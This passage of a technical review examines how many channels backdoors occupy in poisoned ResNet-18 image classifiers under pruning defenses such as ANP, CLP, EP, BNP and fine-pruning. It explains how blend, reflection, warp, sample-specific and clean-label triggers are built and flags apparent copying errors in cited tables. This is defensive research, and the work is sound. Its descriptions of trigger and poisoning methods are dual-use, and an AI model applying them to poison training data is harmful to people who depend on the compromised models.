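Convolution also offers a simpler way to detect blended noise. The same filter slides over the whole image, so a filter that responds to fine grain will respond almost everywhere, whatever the exact pattern. For example, a filter that subtracts neighboring pixels gives nearly zero on the smooth parts of a photograph and a small response to noise. Once the network has set the negative responses to zero, a later layer can average about a thousand of the small positive ones into one reliable signal. A blend of random noise might therefore need no more channels than a patch, while a blended cartoon might need more because its large, smooth shapes look more like ordinary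 picture content.

### Eight prunings of one backdoor

Wu and Wang pruned the same blended backdoor with eight settings of ANP. They varied the perturbation budget ε and the number of steps in the search for the most harmful perturbation. They kept the mask threshold at 0.2, so the optimization determined how many units were pruned.

| Budget ε | Steps | Units pruned | Share of 4,810 | ASR | Clean accuracy |
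|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | – | 0 | 0% | 100.00% | 94.82% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 159 | 3.3% | 65.19% | 93.62% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 188 | 3.9% | 13.40% | 93.07% |
| 0.1 | 5 | 235 | 4.9% | 1.06% | 92.95% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 259 | 5.4% | 0.90% | 92.72% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 233 | 4.8% | 0.46% | 93.44% |
| 0.4 | 2 | 239 | 5.0% | 1.30% | 94.07% |
| 0.4 | 5 | 281 | 5.8% | 5.30% | 93.57% |
| 0.4 | 10 | 296 | 6.2% | 31.34% | 94.28% |

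With the large budget, the ASR rises as ANP prunes more. This rules out the conclusion that the backdoor occupies between 188 and 235 units, which the small-budget results alone would support. The set of 296 units almost certainly lacks some of the channels that made the set of 233 sufficient.

Wu and Wang argue that a single step with a small budget is too weak to separate backdoor channels from harmless ones, so extra steps help. With a large budget, many more units become sensitive, and a thorough search flags too many of them. In support of this, pruning 296 units lowered clean accuracy by only half a percentage point, less than pruning 233 did, so many of the units that ANP chose with ten steps probably mattered little to either task.

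The same backdoor can therefore yield very different counts under different rankings, even when the rankings come from one method on one network. The smallest successful set had 233 units, so the blend needed at most that many. The sets are also not nested, so the set of 235 channels is not the set of 188 plus 47 missing channels.

The 233 units are 4.8% of the network, and the patch backdoor in the same paper survived until ANP had removed about 5%. These figures were measured differently, so they don't show that a blend and a patch occupy equal shares of ResNet-18. The patch figure is the share of units Wu and Wang had pruned, in ranked order, when the ASR fell, while the blend figure is the share of units with masks below a fixed threshold. Both also include harmless units that ANP identifies as fragile, and these may make up most of the 5% whatever the trigger is.

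Removal counts from a second group, Zheng and colleagues, suggest that they do. EP and BNP each brought the blend's ASR below 10% by pruning two channels, the same number EP needed for a patch. Both left a clean accuracy of 94.21% and an ASR of 3.40%, so they very probably pruned the same two channels. ANP had to prune 27 channels for the blend and four for the patch. Based on ANP alone, the blend would seem almost seven times as spread out as the patch, but EP and BNP needed to prune only two channels in the same network.

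This is the best evidence available, and it goes against the expectation that a whole-image trigger needs many channels. But it comes from one trained network, and the trigger pattern may have been easier for that network to detect than a cartoon or a photograph.

### What fine-pruning can tell

Results from fine-pruning seem to suggest the opposite. In Wu and Wang's experiments, it reduced the patch's ASR to 5.34% but the blend's ASR remained at 65.39%. Fine-pruning removes channels only from the last convolutional layer, so one explanation is that the blend uses too many of that layer's channels. Another is that the channels carrying the blend are also active on clean images, as in Veldanda and Garg's sunglasses networks, so fine-pruning reaches them too late even if there are few of them.

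Much of the gap appears even without pruning. Fine-pruning ends with retraining on clean images, and retraining alone left an ASR of 11.70% for the patch and 47.17% for the blend at the lower of the two learning rates that Wu and Wang tried. The blend results also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points for fine-pruning and 20 for retraining alone.

The amount of clean data matters even more.

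| Clean images available | Patch: ASR after fine-pruning | Blend: ASR after fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30.71% | 99.95% |
| 500 | 5.34% | 65.39% |
| 5,000 | 1.83% | 0.38% |

All three rows apparently use the same backdoored networks, since the accuracy and ASR before the defense are identical. The number of channels that carry the blend therefore cannot have changed between rows, but fine-pruning went from total failure to complete success. The ASR of 65.39% shows how well the defense worked with 500 images, not how many channels carry the blend.

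CLP gives more direct evidence because it never retrains the network. On CIFAR-10, with u = 3, it reduced the ASR of a blended attack from 99.62% to 1.90%, while clean accuracy fell only from 94.17% to 94.07%. Zheng and colleagues found this attack one of the easier ones to defend against, because any u between 3 and 5 worked about equally well. At u = 5, CLP can prune at most 170 channels in ResNet-18, and no more than 19 in a layer of 512. If the backdoor filled much of the last layer, pruning so few channels would not remove it. The result on Tiny ImageNet was similar. With u = 5, the ASR fell from 99.70% to 0.74%, and clean accuracy from 63.30% to 63.12%.

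Poor ranking of the channels and weak retraining on only 500 images therefore explain the failure of fine-pruning better than a widely spread backdoor does. This comparison is between two groups' networks, one with 5% of the other classes' images poisoned and the other with 10% of the training set poisoned. Zheng and colleagues' experiments provide a check within a single network, where peak-activation pruning left the blend with an ASR of 99.77% even though pruning two channels was enough to remove the backdoor.

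The poisoning rate seems to make little difference to how well CLP removes the blend backdoor. Once the row labels in the Lipschitz paper's comparison are corrected, the blend's ASR after CLP is 0.83% at 1% poisoning, 2.34% at 5% and 1.90% at 10%. The pre-activation paper's results can't be used to check whether the same holds for EP and BNP, because the undefended networks it lists for the blend at 1% and 10% have the same accuracy and practically the same ASR, so one of those entries is probably a copy.

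### Two versions of one result

Zheng and colleagues' two papers also disagree about how well fine-pruning works against the blend on CIFAR-10.

| | Lipschitz paper: clean accuracy | Lipschitz paper: ASR | Pre-activation paper: clean accuracy | Pre-activation paper: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 94.17% | 99.62% | 94.17% | 99.62% |
| Retraining only | 93.90% | 70.27% | 93.90% | 90.27% |
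| Fine-pruning | 90.92% | 3.24% | 70.92% | 90.92% |
| ANP | 93.66% | 5.03% | 93.66% | 5.03% |

Fine-pruning removes the blended-image backdoor according to the Lipschitz paper, but according to the pre-activation paper it leaves the backdoor almost intact and reduces the network's accuracy by a quarter. The two papers' results for the undefended network and for ANP match to two decimals, so different training runs probably don't explain the disagreement. The number 90.92 appears in both fine-pruning rows, once as an accuracy and once as an ASR, and the 70 and 90 in the neighboring entries are swapped. At least one paper appears to contain a copying error.

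Both sets of numbers appear in the published conference versions, and the preprint by Zheng and colleagues repeats those of the Lipschitz paper. The 70.92% accuracy looks wrong, since fine-pruning kept at least 87% against every other attack in the pre-activation paper. The 3.24% ASR is also doubtful, because the text of the Lipschitz paper calls fine-pruning the best defense against the clean-label attack, yet the table lists an ASR of 93.21% for that attack, in the row directly above the blend. If the two ASR values were swapped, the text would fit the table better and fine-pruning would fail against the blend in both papers, but the papers' clean-label results would then conflict instead. Until someone reruns the experiment, neither figure should count as evidence about blended triggers.

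On Tiny ImageNet, both papers list a clean accuracy of 62.49% and an ASR of 0.61% for ANP against the blend, although their undefended networks differ and ANP had 1,000 clean images in one paper and 5,000 in the other. These matching results are better treated as one measurement than as two independent ones.

### Reflections as triggers

The Refool attack uses a trigger that resembles a natural reflection, such as the faint second scene in a photograph taken through a window. Like a blend, it can affect most of the image, but a reflection is made of shapes and shading also found in ordinary pictures. It was harder to prune than random noise in several of Zheng and colleagues' tests. The removal counts below are for CIFAR-10 and an ASR under 10%, and the ASR columns give the results at each rule's default setting.

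| Rule | Blend, CIFAR-10: ASR | Blend: removal count | Blend, Tiny ImageNet: ASR | Refool, CIFAR-10: ASR | Refool: removal count | Refool, Tiny ImageNet: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 99.62% | – | 99.83% | 98.40% | – | 80.61% |
| EP | 2.24% | 2 | 0.69% | 8.90% | 79 | 17.07% |
| BNP | 2.71% | 2 | 0.85% | 6.48% | 6 | 23.79% |
| ANP | 5.03% | 27 | 0.61% | 26.96% | 186 | 0.21% |

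On CIFAR-10, all three rules had to prune more channels for Refool than for the blend. BNP needed to prune six, or about one channel in 800. EP needed 79, and ANP needed 186, by which point clean accuracy had fallen to 63.91%. Since pruning six channels was enough, even this backdoor is concentrated, and EP and ANP needed more mostly because they ranked the channels poorly.

Refool may depend less on any one channel. Zheng and colleagues plotted how much the backdoor loss fell when they removed single channels from a late layer. The plots' scales extend to about 15 for a patch, 6 for the blend and 1.5 for Refool. The Refool plot shows a different layer, and the loss before pruning may also differ between attacks, so the ratios mean little. Still, the Refool backdoor survives the loss of any one channel but not of six together, as one would expect if several channels can substitute for one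 another.

Zheng and colleagues found that their BNP rule could remove the patch, blend and clean-label attacks on CIFAR-10 with only ten clean images, but needed more for Refool. They suggest this may be because, with Refool, clean and triggered images produce more similar values in the backdoor channels, with closer means and variances. In the earlier example with 10% poisoning, BNP's formula gives a divergence of about 0.28 for a shift of five standard deviations, but only 0.036 for a shift of two. Errors in estimating the clean mean and variance from a few images can easily hide the smaller value.

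Less poisoning also weakens the signal used to rank channels, because fewer triggered images contribute to the recorded statistics. At 1% poisoning, a shift of five standard deviations gives a divergence of only about 0.012. Refool was harder to remove at that rate: EP left an ASR of 24.08% and BNP 21.22%, compared with 4.51% and 2.08% at 5% poisoning. The backdoor may have occupied more channels in the lightly poisoned network, but the weaker signal is enough to explain the result.

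On Tiny ImageNet, the order of the rules reverses. ANP, the weakest of the three against Refool on CIFAR-10, reduced the ASR to 0.21%, while EP and BNP left it at 17.07% and 23.79%. With u = 4, EP and BNP could prune at most 275 channels, whereas ANP had no such limit. Removing the backdoor may have required pruning more channels than that, or EP and BNP may have ranked the wrong channels first. The number of channels ANP pruned would help to decide between these explanations, but the removal counts for Refool cover only CIFAR-10. Before pruning, Refool's ASR was 80.61%, lower than that of any other attack except the clean-label attack, and the network's clean accuracy was only 53.26%.

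Whether Refool is harder to remove than the noise blend varies, even under the same rule. In WideResNet-28-1, a deeper and much narrower residual network than ResNet-18, EP reduced Refool's ASR on CIFAR-10 from 97.28% to 0.74% but left the noise blend's at 6.40%. BNP again produced the opposite order, with 2.87% for Refool and 1.52% for the blend.

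## Warped and sample-specific triggers

An attacker who uses a patch or a blend adds the same pattern to every poisoned image, so the network has to learn only one pattern. WaNet, the input-aware attack (IAB) and the sample-specific backdoor attack (SSBA) change different pixels in different images. Some pruning rules other than fine-pruning remove all three of these backdoors while leaving most of the network intact. Fine-pruning curves had seemed to show that the three backdoors occupy many more channels than a patch, as they should if a network needs a separate detector for each variant of the trigger.

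### How the attacks make their triggers

A WaNet attacker draws a small grid of random shifts before training and enlarges it to the size of the image, so that neighboring pixels move by similar amounts. Every poisoned image goes through this same warp. If w(p) is the shift at position p, the warped image takes its value at p from position p + w(p) of the original image x. For small shifts the change is roughly

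x(p + w(p)) − x(p) ≈ w(p) · ∇x(p)

where ∇x(p) is the slope of the brightness at p. The warp is the same for all images, but the slope differs from one to the next. In a clear sky the slope is zero, so nothing changes. On an edge where brightness rises by 40 levels per pixel, a half-pixel shift adds 20 levels. On an edge where it falls at the same rate, the same shift subtracts 20. Over many images these increases and decreases tend to cancel, so a filter tuned to one fixed brightness pattern has little to match.

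Warping also blurs fine detail slightly, because it computes values between pixels by averaging the neighboring pixels. A few channels might be enough to detect blur, but WaNet's training procedure makes this shortcut less useful. According to *SoK* (Abad, Tajalli and colleagues, 2023), a systematic comparison of backdoor triggers, the attacker warps and relabels 10% of the training images, then applies the warp with added random noise to another 20%, which keep their true labels. Both sets are blurred, so blur alone no longer predicts the target class.

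IAB's second network, the generator, takes an image and produces a pattern for that image alone. Some training images carry a pattern made for a different image and keep their true labels, so the classifier learns to respond to a pattern only on the image it was made for. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2023) point out in *Imperceptible Sample-Specific Backdoor to DNN with Denoising Autoencoder* that the attacker needs a new generator for every classifier and that the patterns are visible.

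SSBA, described in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020), uses steganography, the practice of hiding messages in pictures. The attacker first trains an encoder and a decoder on clean images. The encoder learns to hide a short string in an image while changing its appearance as little as possible, and the decoder learns to read the string back. The attacker then uses the encoder to write one string, such as the name of the target class, into a tenth of the classifier's training images and relabels them. The same string produces different pixel changes in each image.

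Only IAB trains the trigger and the classifier together. WaNet fixes its warp in advance, and the SSBA attacker supplies poisoned data to a victim who trains in the usual way. Joint training lets IAB's generator adapt its patterns to the channels that the classifier develops. If IAB occupied more or fewer channels than a patch, the cause could therefore be the joint training rather than the trigger's variation between images.

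### The argument for a wider spread

Fine-pruning assumes that backdoor channels are inactive. Li and colleagues suggest that this assumption holds for fixed triggers because a network needs only a few independent neurons to encode a simple pattern. They add that it may not hold for sample-specific triggers, which are more complicated. They are suggesting both that the backdoor for such triggers uses more channels and that it shares those channels with ordinary images.

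The SSBA paper tested fine-pruning on ResNet-18 models trained separately on 200 ImageNet classes, with 500 images per class, and on photographs of 100 celebrities. After 20% of the channels in the last convolutional layer were pruned (about 102 of 512), SSBA still had an attack success rate (ASR) above 95% on both datasets. The ASR of BadNets had fallen sharply, and that of the paper's "blended" attack was below 10%. The contrast was similar in VGG-16 on ImageNet, but the blended attack's ASR didn't fall below 10% until 60% of the channels were pruned, when SSBA's was still above 95%.

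The result supports the idea that SSBA shares channels with clean images, but it is only weak evidence of how many channels SSBA needs. As with Veldanda and Garg's sunglasses trigger, a few channels that are active on clean images could produce the same curve as a few hundred.

The blended attack in this test also represents whole-image triggers poorly. Its trigger is a 20×20 white square with a cross in one corner, mixed in at 10% strength, and it covers less than 1% of a 224×224 image. Judging by the signal-to-noise ratios that Li and colleagues report, SSBA's total squared pixel change is about 70 times larger. The blended trigger is so faint that it may fail once the network loses a little sensitivity, however many channels carry it. Faintness cannot explain the BadNets result, though, because that square is at full strength and its total squared pixel change is about 1.4 times SSBA's.

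Another experiment casts doubt on the idea that SSBA resists pruning because its trigger varies between images. Li and colleagues gave each test image a trigger computed for a different image. Only 23.3% of these mismatched triggers worked on ImageNet, but 98.1% worked on the celebrity photographs, perhaps because aligned faces look so alike. Although the face trigger was close to universal, the backdoor resisted pruning about as well as it did on ImageNet, losing less than five percentage points. If sample-specific patterns caused the resistance, the face backdoor should have been easier to prune.

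Wang and colleagues found similar curves with a more strictly sample-specific trigger. They mark the edges or corners of an image, or add noise to it, and pass the image through a network that removes most of the visible marks. A trigger computed for one image worked on another less than 2% of the time. In ResNet-18 on ImageNet, pruning 30% of the channels lowered the ASR of their attacks by 4.82% on average, while the BadNets attack failed.

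Their blended attack is a fairer comparison than the faint square, because it changes the image more than their own triggers do. Its success rate fell by 32% in the same ResNet-18 test, so about two-thirds of the triggered images still fooled the network. In VGG-16 on celebrity faces it fell by 83%, while the drop for the sample-specific triggers averaged 14.15%. A fixed pattern can thus partly survive the same pruning, but how well depends heavily on the network and dataset.

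### Other rankings on Tiny ImageNet

Rules that do not rely on clean activity give very different results. The table below combines results from the two papers by Zheng and colleagues, all for ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet. The ceilings come from the bound derived earlier and are not counts of pruned channels.

| Rule | Ceiling, of 4,800 channels | WaNet: ASR | IAB: ASR | SSBA: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
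| No pruning | – | 99.92% or 99.98% | 98.28% | 99.78% |
| Peak activation | – | 99.84% | 86.97% | 99.98% |
| ANP | – | 86.98% | 4.67% | 1.01% |
| CLP, u = 5 | 170 | 1.57% | 8.70% | 0.42% |
| EP, u = 4 | 275 | 0.02% | 0.60% | 0.11% |
| BNP, u = 4 | 275 | 0.01% | 0.60% | 0.01% |

EP and BNP all but eliminated the WaNet backdoor, and BNP left clean accuracy at 61.58%, slightly above the original 61.47%. Peak-activation pruning reduced clean accuracy to 42.01% and left the backdoor untouched, while ANP reduced clean accuracy to 54.82% and left an ASR of 86.98%. Those two failures alone would suggest that the backdoor is spread through the whole network. Zheng and colleagues instead conclude that the principles behind both rules fail to find the backdoor channels here, and the EP and BNP results support that conclusion.

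Both papers report the same accuracy and ASR for ANP on WaNet, although they start from different WaNet networks, with clean accuracies of 60.76% and 61.47%. This is presumably one measurement printed twice, and it isn't clear which network it belongs to. CLP and BNP apparently removed WaNet from two separately trained networks, so the finding that a limited set of channels is enough does not depend on a single training run. For IAB and SSBA, the starting scores match exactly, which suggests that both papers used the same networks.

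At u = 5, CLP can remove at most 19 channels from a layer of 512, fewer than the 102 that SSBA survived losing in the fine-pruning test. CLP still reduced SSBA's ASR to 0.42%. The two tests used different networks and image sizes, and CLP can also prune earlier layers, which may contain the channels the backdoor depends on. Even so, removing so few channels would not disable a backdoor that depended on a large part of every layer.

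EP and BNP add a more specific reason to doubt that each image activates its own set of channels. Both rules detect channels whose values differ consistently between triggered and clean images. If the triggers fell into ten equal groups, each activating different channels, then poisoning 10% of the training images would shift a given channel on only 1% of the training images. BNP's signal would be as weak as it is at 1% poisoning. Its success suggests that at least some channels respond similarly to triggers that differ pixel by pixel.

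Such a common response is plausible for SSBA because one decoder can read the same string from any picture. The classifiers also responded to the triggers without a recognizable picture around them. When Li and colleagues put triggers on images of pure random noise, the ImageNet classifiers assigned all of the images to the target class, and the face classifiers assigned 99.9%.

The weight changes that led Wu and Wang to ANP also made an IAB network send most of the clean images it misclassified to the attacker's class. A clean network's errors did not favor that class. This is consistent with varied detectors feeding a few shared channels that push the output toward the target. Pruning the shared channels would then remove the backdoor, however many detectors lay upstream. The removal count measures the narrowest point in the path, so it can be low even when many early channels detect the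 trigger.

CLP lowered the SSBA network's clean accuracy by 3.0 percentage points, EP by 2.3 and BNP by 1.9, whereas CLP lowered the patch network's by only 0.05. This is weak evidence that some of SSBA's channels also help with clean images, as Li and colleagues suggested. But EP and BNP also lowered the clean accuracy of the network with a plain noise blend by about two points, so the loss may come from harmless channels that those rules prune.

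The Tiny ImageNet results show that warped and sample-specific backdoors need not occupy a large share of ResNet-18. Removing at most 3.5% of the channels was enough for WaNet and SSBA. CLP left a noticeable part of the IAB backdoor, but EP and BNP removed nearly all of it by pruning at most 5.7% of the channels. Whether these triggers need more channels than a patch is still open. The patch in Zheng and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network needed only two channels, and an upper limit of 170 for a warp means that it could also need two, or 80 times as many. Settling this would require removal counts for a patch and a warp under the same pruning rule, in networks trained the same way, at the same final ASR.

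### CIFAR-10 and the effect of retraining

The smaller CIFAR-10 dataset gives looser ceilings but allows a comparison with defenses that retrain the network.

| Defense | WaNet: ASR | IAB: ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.67% | 97.91% |
| Retraining only | 9.37% | 9.52% |
| Fine-pruning | 1.03% | 21.33% or 16.13% |
| Peak activation | 99.74% | 88.48% |
| ANP | 0.51% | 10.61% |
| CLP, u = 3 | 0.56% | 9.88% |
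| EP, u = 3 | 2.80% | 0.94% |
| BNP, u = 3 | 3.39% | 0.64% |

ANP removes WaNet here almost completely, with negligible loss of clean accuracy, so warping did not make ANP's failure on Tiny ImageNet inevitable. ANP's results for IAB also vary between research groups. Wu and Wang reduced the ASR of their own IAB network from 98.49% to 0.88%, and that of an all-to-all version from 92.88% to 0.86%.

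CLP performs worst against IAB on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, EP and BNP left an ASR below 1%, while CLP left nearly 10%. All three methods worked under the same ceiling and very probably on the same network, so a sufficient set of channels existed within the ceiling and CLP missed part of it. This may be because Zheng and colleagues designed CLP to find channels that greatly amplify small changes. IAB's patterns are visible, and its generator is trained alongside the classifier, so the backdoor may need less amplification. A channel could then carry the trigger without unusually large weights. The results don't test this explanation directly.

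In the second row of the table, retraining on 500 clean images without pruning lowered WaNet's ASR by 90 percentage points. Fine-pruning lowered it by nearly 99 points, but retraining alone would have produced most of that drop. The final ASR of 1.03% is therefore not evidence that the channels carrying WaNet's backdoor are few or easy to find.

Fine-pruning can remove a backdoor less effectively than retraining alone. In Wu and Wang's IAB network, retraining alone reduced ASR to 0.99%, while fine-pruning left it at 20.73%. For the all-to-all version, the figures were 1.36% and 32.36%. Removing channels is unlikely to have strengthened the backdoor. The retraining step in fine-pruning was probably gentler, since clean accuracy was 91.57% after fine-pruning and 88.68% after retraining alone. The 20.73% therefore probably reflects how hard the defender retrained the network rather than how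 many channels carry the backdoor.

Abad and colleagues saw the same problem when they varied the share of channels pruned on CIFAR-10. They tested AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152, and after each pruning they retrained for two epochs, a tenth of the original number. The ASR of WaNet and SSBA had already dropped sharply with 0% pruned, and it stayed at around 10% as they pruned more. Their definition of ASR appears to include images from the target class itself, in which case a ten-class network without a backdoor would also score about 10%.

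However, the backdoors Abad and colleagues tested were easier to erase than most. They started from networks pretrained on ImageNet and froze nearly all the convolutional weights, so the backdoor had to form mainly in the final layer and the batch-normalization settings. They also poisoned at most 2% of the images. Before any defense, WaNet's ASR never exceeded 59% and SSBA's never exceeded 90%, while BadNets reached 99%. These experiments show that retraining can produce the whole effect usually credited to fine-pruning, but they reveal little about how a network trained from scratch distributes a warp among its channels.

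On Tiny ImageNet, where Zheng and colleagues trained their networks on the poisoned data, retraining alone was much less effective. Fine-pruning is no more useful as a measure there, because the two papers report conflicting effects.

| Attack | Lipschitz paper: retraining only | Lipschitz paper: fine-pruning | Pre-activation paper: retraining only | Pre-activation paper: fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
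| WaNet | 97.45% | 23.70% | 99.96% | 100.00% |
| IAB | 89.89% | 0.21% | 99.10% | 98.47% |
| SSBA | 73.11% | 4.68% | 33.19% | 31.96% |

The Lipschitz paper reports that adding pruning to retraining removes IAB entirely and most of the other two backdoors, while the pre-activation paper reports almost no added benefit. The defender had 1,000 clean images in the first paper and 5,000 in the second, so fine-pruning did worse where the defender had more clean images. Different pruning fractions or retraining settings could explain the gap, as could a copying error like the one that seems to affect the blend results.

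Both papers very probably started from the same IAB and SSBA networks, so each backdoor would have occupied the same number of channels in both papers. Yet after fine-pruning, the ASR of IAB is 0.21% in one paper and 98.47% in the other. A reader would infer from the first figure that a few inactive channels in the last layer carry the backdoor, and from the second that fine-pruning cannot remove it.

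## Clean-label attacks

A person inspecting a training set poisoned with BadNets can spot the attack, because pictures of trucks and dogs are labeled as planes. A clean-label attacker avoids this by altering only pictures of the target class, so each poisoned picture contains evidence for its label. The backdoor may therefore form in channels that the network also uses to recognize that class. Such a backdoor would be hard to prune without making the network worse at recognizing the class, even if it occupied only a few channels.

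### Checkerboards and stripes

Wu and Wang tested two clean-label attacks on ResNet-18, both with planes as the target class. In each attack, they altered 80% of the planes in the CIFAR-10 training set, or 8% of all training images. The network can classify the remaining planes only by their content, so it still learns what a plane looks like.

In the label-consistent attack, the trigger is a 3×3 checkerboard in each of the four corners. The attacker also adds adversarial noise, which changes each pixel value by at most 16 out of 255 to make the image as hard as possible to classify. A picture of a plane still looks like a plane to a person, but a classifier detects few of a plane's typical features, so the checkerboards are easier to learn. The trained network assigned 99.94% of triggered test images to the target class and classified 93.78% of clean images correctly, almost the same as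 with BadNets.

The sinusoidal attack, SIG, adds a sine wave to the picture, producing regular light and dark stripes. It uses no adversarial noise. Its ASR before any defense was 94.26%.

In both attacks, the trigger appears only on planes during training, but at test time it has to work on trucks, dogs and every other class.

### Why a class and its trigger might share channels

For each image, training raises the score of the labeled class in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability that the network already gives that class. If a truck with a BadNets patch is labeled "plane" and p is 0.01, this factor is 0.99, and only the patch can account for the label. If a plane with the patch is correctly labeled and p is 0.95, the factor is only 0.05, so training does little to teach the network the trigger. Adversarial noise that lowers p to 0.3 raises the factor to 0.7. SIG works without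 noise, perhaps because stripes are easier to learn than planes and the network learns them early in training, while p is still low.

Training on a poisoned image strengthens the active channels that favor the target class. In an image of a plane, these may include channels that respond to wings and channels that respond to the checkerboard trigger, and training does not discourage a channel from responding to both. With BadNets, a channel that needed wings to activate would be useless on an image of a truck with the trigger. In a clean-label network, pruning a channel that responds to both wings and the trigger would weaken both the backdoor and the recognition of planes.

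The sharing is limited because the trigger also works on pictures without wings. The channels that carry the backdoor must respond to the trigger on its own, though they may also respond to other features.

Overall clean accuracy is a poor test for this kind of damage, because a loss of 12 percentage points on planes alone would lower the average over ten classes by only 1.2 points.

### Few channels or separable channels

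How many channels carry a backdoor and how easily a defender can distinguish them from useful channels are separate questions. CLP illustrates this because it prunes only channels whose weight score is more than u standard deviations above the layer's mean. If pruning a 512-channel layer harms clean accuracy only when u is below 3, CLP can remove a backdoor channel without that harm only if the channel scores more than 3 standard deviations above the mean.

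| Backdoor channels | Their scores, in standard deviations above the mean | Values of u that remove the backdoor without harm |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.0 | 3 to 6 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 3 to 3.2 |
| 15 | 5.5 | 3 to 5.5 |

The width of the safe range for u depends on the gap in scores between backdoor channels and useful ones, and is a poor indicator of how many backdoor channels there are. Two backdoor channels with scores of 3.2 leave almost no safe range, but the range is wide if their scores are 6. Fifteen channels with scores of 5.5 are also easy to remove.

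Zheng and colleagues plotted ASR and clean accuracy against u for five attacks on CIFAR-10. The label-consistent attack had the narrowest range of u between the collapse of ASR and the start of the drop in clean accuracy. They suggest that its channels may have less extreme Lipschitz bounds than those of the other attacks. At the default u of 3, CLP reduced the attack's ASR from 100% to 2.84%, but clean accuracy fell from 93.14% to 91.89%. This loss of 1.25 percentage points was the largest among the seven attacks they tested on this dataset, compared with 0.40 for the patch and 0.10 for the blend. The loss could have been spread over all ten classes or confined to planes, in which case accuracy on planes would have fallen by 12.5 points.

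The narrow range shows that CLP's score does a poor job of separating these backdoor channels from useful ones. It doesn't show that the backdoor channels also help classify clean inputs, because a channel can serve only the backdoor and still have weights of ordinary size.

How well a backdoor separates from ordinary recognition also depends on the score used to rank the units. Wu and Wang ranked the units of one BadNets network in two ways, with ANP and with a plain version that optimizes the masks for clean accuracy alone, without perturbing the weights. Once they had pruned more than 5% of the units, ASR was low under both rankings, but clean accuracy fell sharply under the plain ranking and stayed fairly high under ANP. Wu and Wang attribute this to the plain ranking mixing backdoor units with units that the network needs to tell the classes apart. A defender with only the plain ranking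 could easily have concluded that the patch shared its channels with ordinary recognition.

### Clean-label backdoors that prune easily

ANP removed the clean-label attacks with the least loss of clean accuracy. In Wu and Wang's experiments with 500 clean images, it reduced SIG's ASR to 0.28% and clean accuracy by only 0.24 percentage points, the smallest loss among six attacks. The label-consistent attack kept the highest ASR of the six, 3.98%, but removing it reduced clean accuracy by 1.11 points, compared with 3.53 for the BadNets patch. If the clean-label backdoors had shared many channels with the target class, pruning them should have caused some of the largest losses of clean accuracy.

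ANP didn't need special settings for the label-consistent attack either. Wu and Wang varied the weight ANP gives to ordinary clean accuracy, as opposed to accuracy under perturbation. ASR stayed low for the patch, blend and label-consistent attacks until that weight exceeded 0.5.

Fine-pruning left SIG with an attack success rate of 0.32%, but retraining alone left it at 0.40%, so pruning added little. The methods differ more when the defender has only 50 clean images.

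| Defense with 50 clean images | Label-consistent: ASR | SIG: ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining only, lower learning rate | 50.25% | 12.59% |
| Retraining only, higher learning rate | 22.71% | 0.07% |
| Fine-pruning | 1.35% | 0.13% |
| ANP | 0.23% | 2.85% |

Retraining gave very uneven results, which the averages don't show. At the higher learning rate, the ASR of the label-consistent attack had a standard deviation of 43.19 points over five runs, which is what four runs near 3% and one near 100% would give. Fine-pruning was much more consistent, with a standard deviation of 1.00 points. Its pruning step probably helped, so the backdoor probably depended on last-layer channels that were fairly inactive on clean images rather than on channels that clean images also use.

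Fine-pruning lowered the clean accuracy of the label-consistent network by 4.5 points, compared with 3.0 for the patch and 3.5 for the blend. It may have removed some channels that were useful for clean inputs before it reached the ones that carried the backdoor.

Weight perturbations give another sign of dormant channels. When Wu and Wang perturbed the weights of a SIG network, it misclassified clean images mostly as the target class. SIG leaves the class sizes unchanged, so the network can't have favored the target class because it saw more examples of it, as a BadNets network might after images are relabeled. Wu and Wang also trained a clean network on a set with an enlarged target class, and it was hardly more fragile than an ordinary clean network.

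On Tiny ImageNet, pruning a limited set of channels was again enough to disable the label-consistent attack. CLP reduced its ASR from 84.74% to 0.41% by pruning at most 170 channels. In a separately trained network, Zheng and colleagues reduced it from 56.58% to 0.10% with EP and 0.05% with BNP, each of which could prune at most 275 channels. The backdoor in that network already failed on more than 40% of triggered images before pruning, so it may have been easier to disable than a reliable one.

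Clean accuracy fell by 0.23 points under CLP, 1.14 under EP and 0.75 under BNP. These small losses don't rule out shared channels, because the target class makes up only one image in 200. Misclassifying every image in that class would lower overall accuracy by at most half a point.

### One attack and three outcomes

Results for the label-consistent attack on CIFAR-10 vary enormously between papers. All three papers used ResNet-18 and gave the defender 500 clean images.

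| | Wu and Wang | Zheng and colleagues, Lipschitz paper | Zheng and colleagues, pre-activation paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy before defense | 93.78% | 93.14% | 94.99% |
| ASR before defense | 99.94% | 100.00% | 98.83% |
| ASR after retraining only | 12.51% or 1.17% | 0.39% | 95.73% |
| ASR after fine-pruning | 3.40% | 93.21% | 99.36% |
| ASR after ANP | 3.98% | 11.76% | 11.76% |

One difference is that Wu and Wang retrained for longer. They used 2,000 steps, with learning rates of 0.01 and 0.02 for plain retraining. In the Lipschitz paper, Zheng and colleagues retrained for 20 passes through the 500 images, or about 80 steps, at a learning rate of 0.005. Fine-pruning took 1,427 seconds in Wu and Wang's experiments and less than 15 seconds in Zheng and colleagues'. Zheng and colleagues' other paper lists the same running times for retraining and fine-pruning as the Lipschitz paper,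 so it probably used the same short schedule.

Short retraining could explain the gap between 3.40% and 99.36%, because retraining alone also failed in the pre-activation paper. It can't explain the 93.21% in the Lipschitz paper, because retraining alone left an ASR of 0.39% there, and pruning inactive channels first should not have made retraining so much less effective.

No single swap of numbers resolves every conflict. The paper's text calls fine-pruning the best defense against this attack, but swapping the 93.21% with the blend's 3.24%, the possible correction raised earlier, would still leave fine-pruning behind retraining alone and CLP. Swapping the 93.21% with retraining's 0.39% would make fine-pruning the best. Retraining would then fail in both papers, but the text doesn't list this attack among those that defeat retraining.

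The networks also differ. Wu and Wang used checkerboards, while the pre-activation paper used randomly generated patterns, and the two groups probably poisoned different numbers of planes. Zheng and colleagues trained two networks that had different accuracy and ASR before ANP, yet both papers list a clean accuracy of 91.13% and an ASR of 11.76% after it. Presumably both printed the same measurement. If so, at least one of the papers compares ANP with other defenses on the wrong network.

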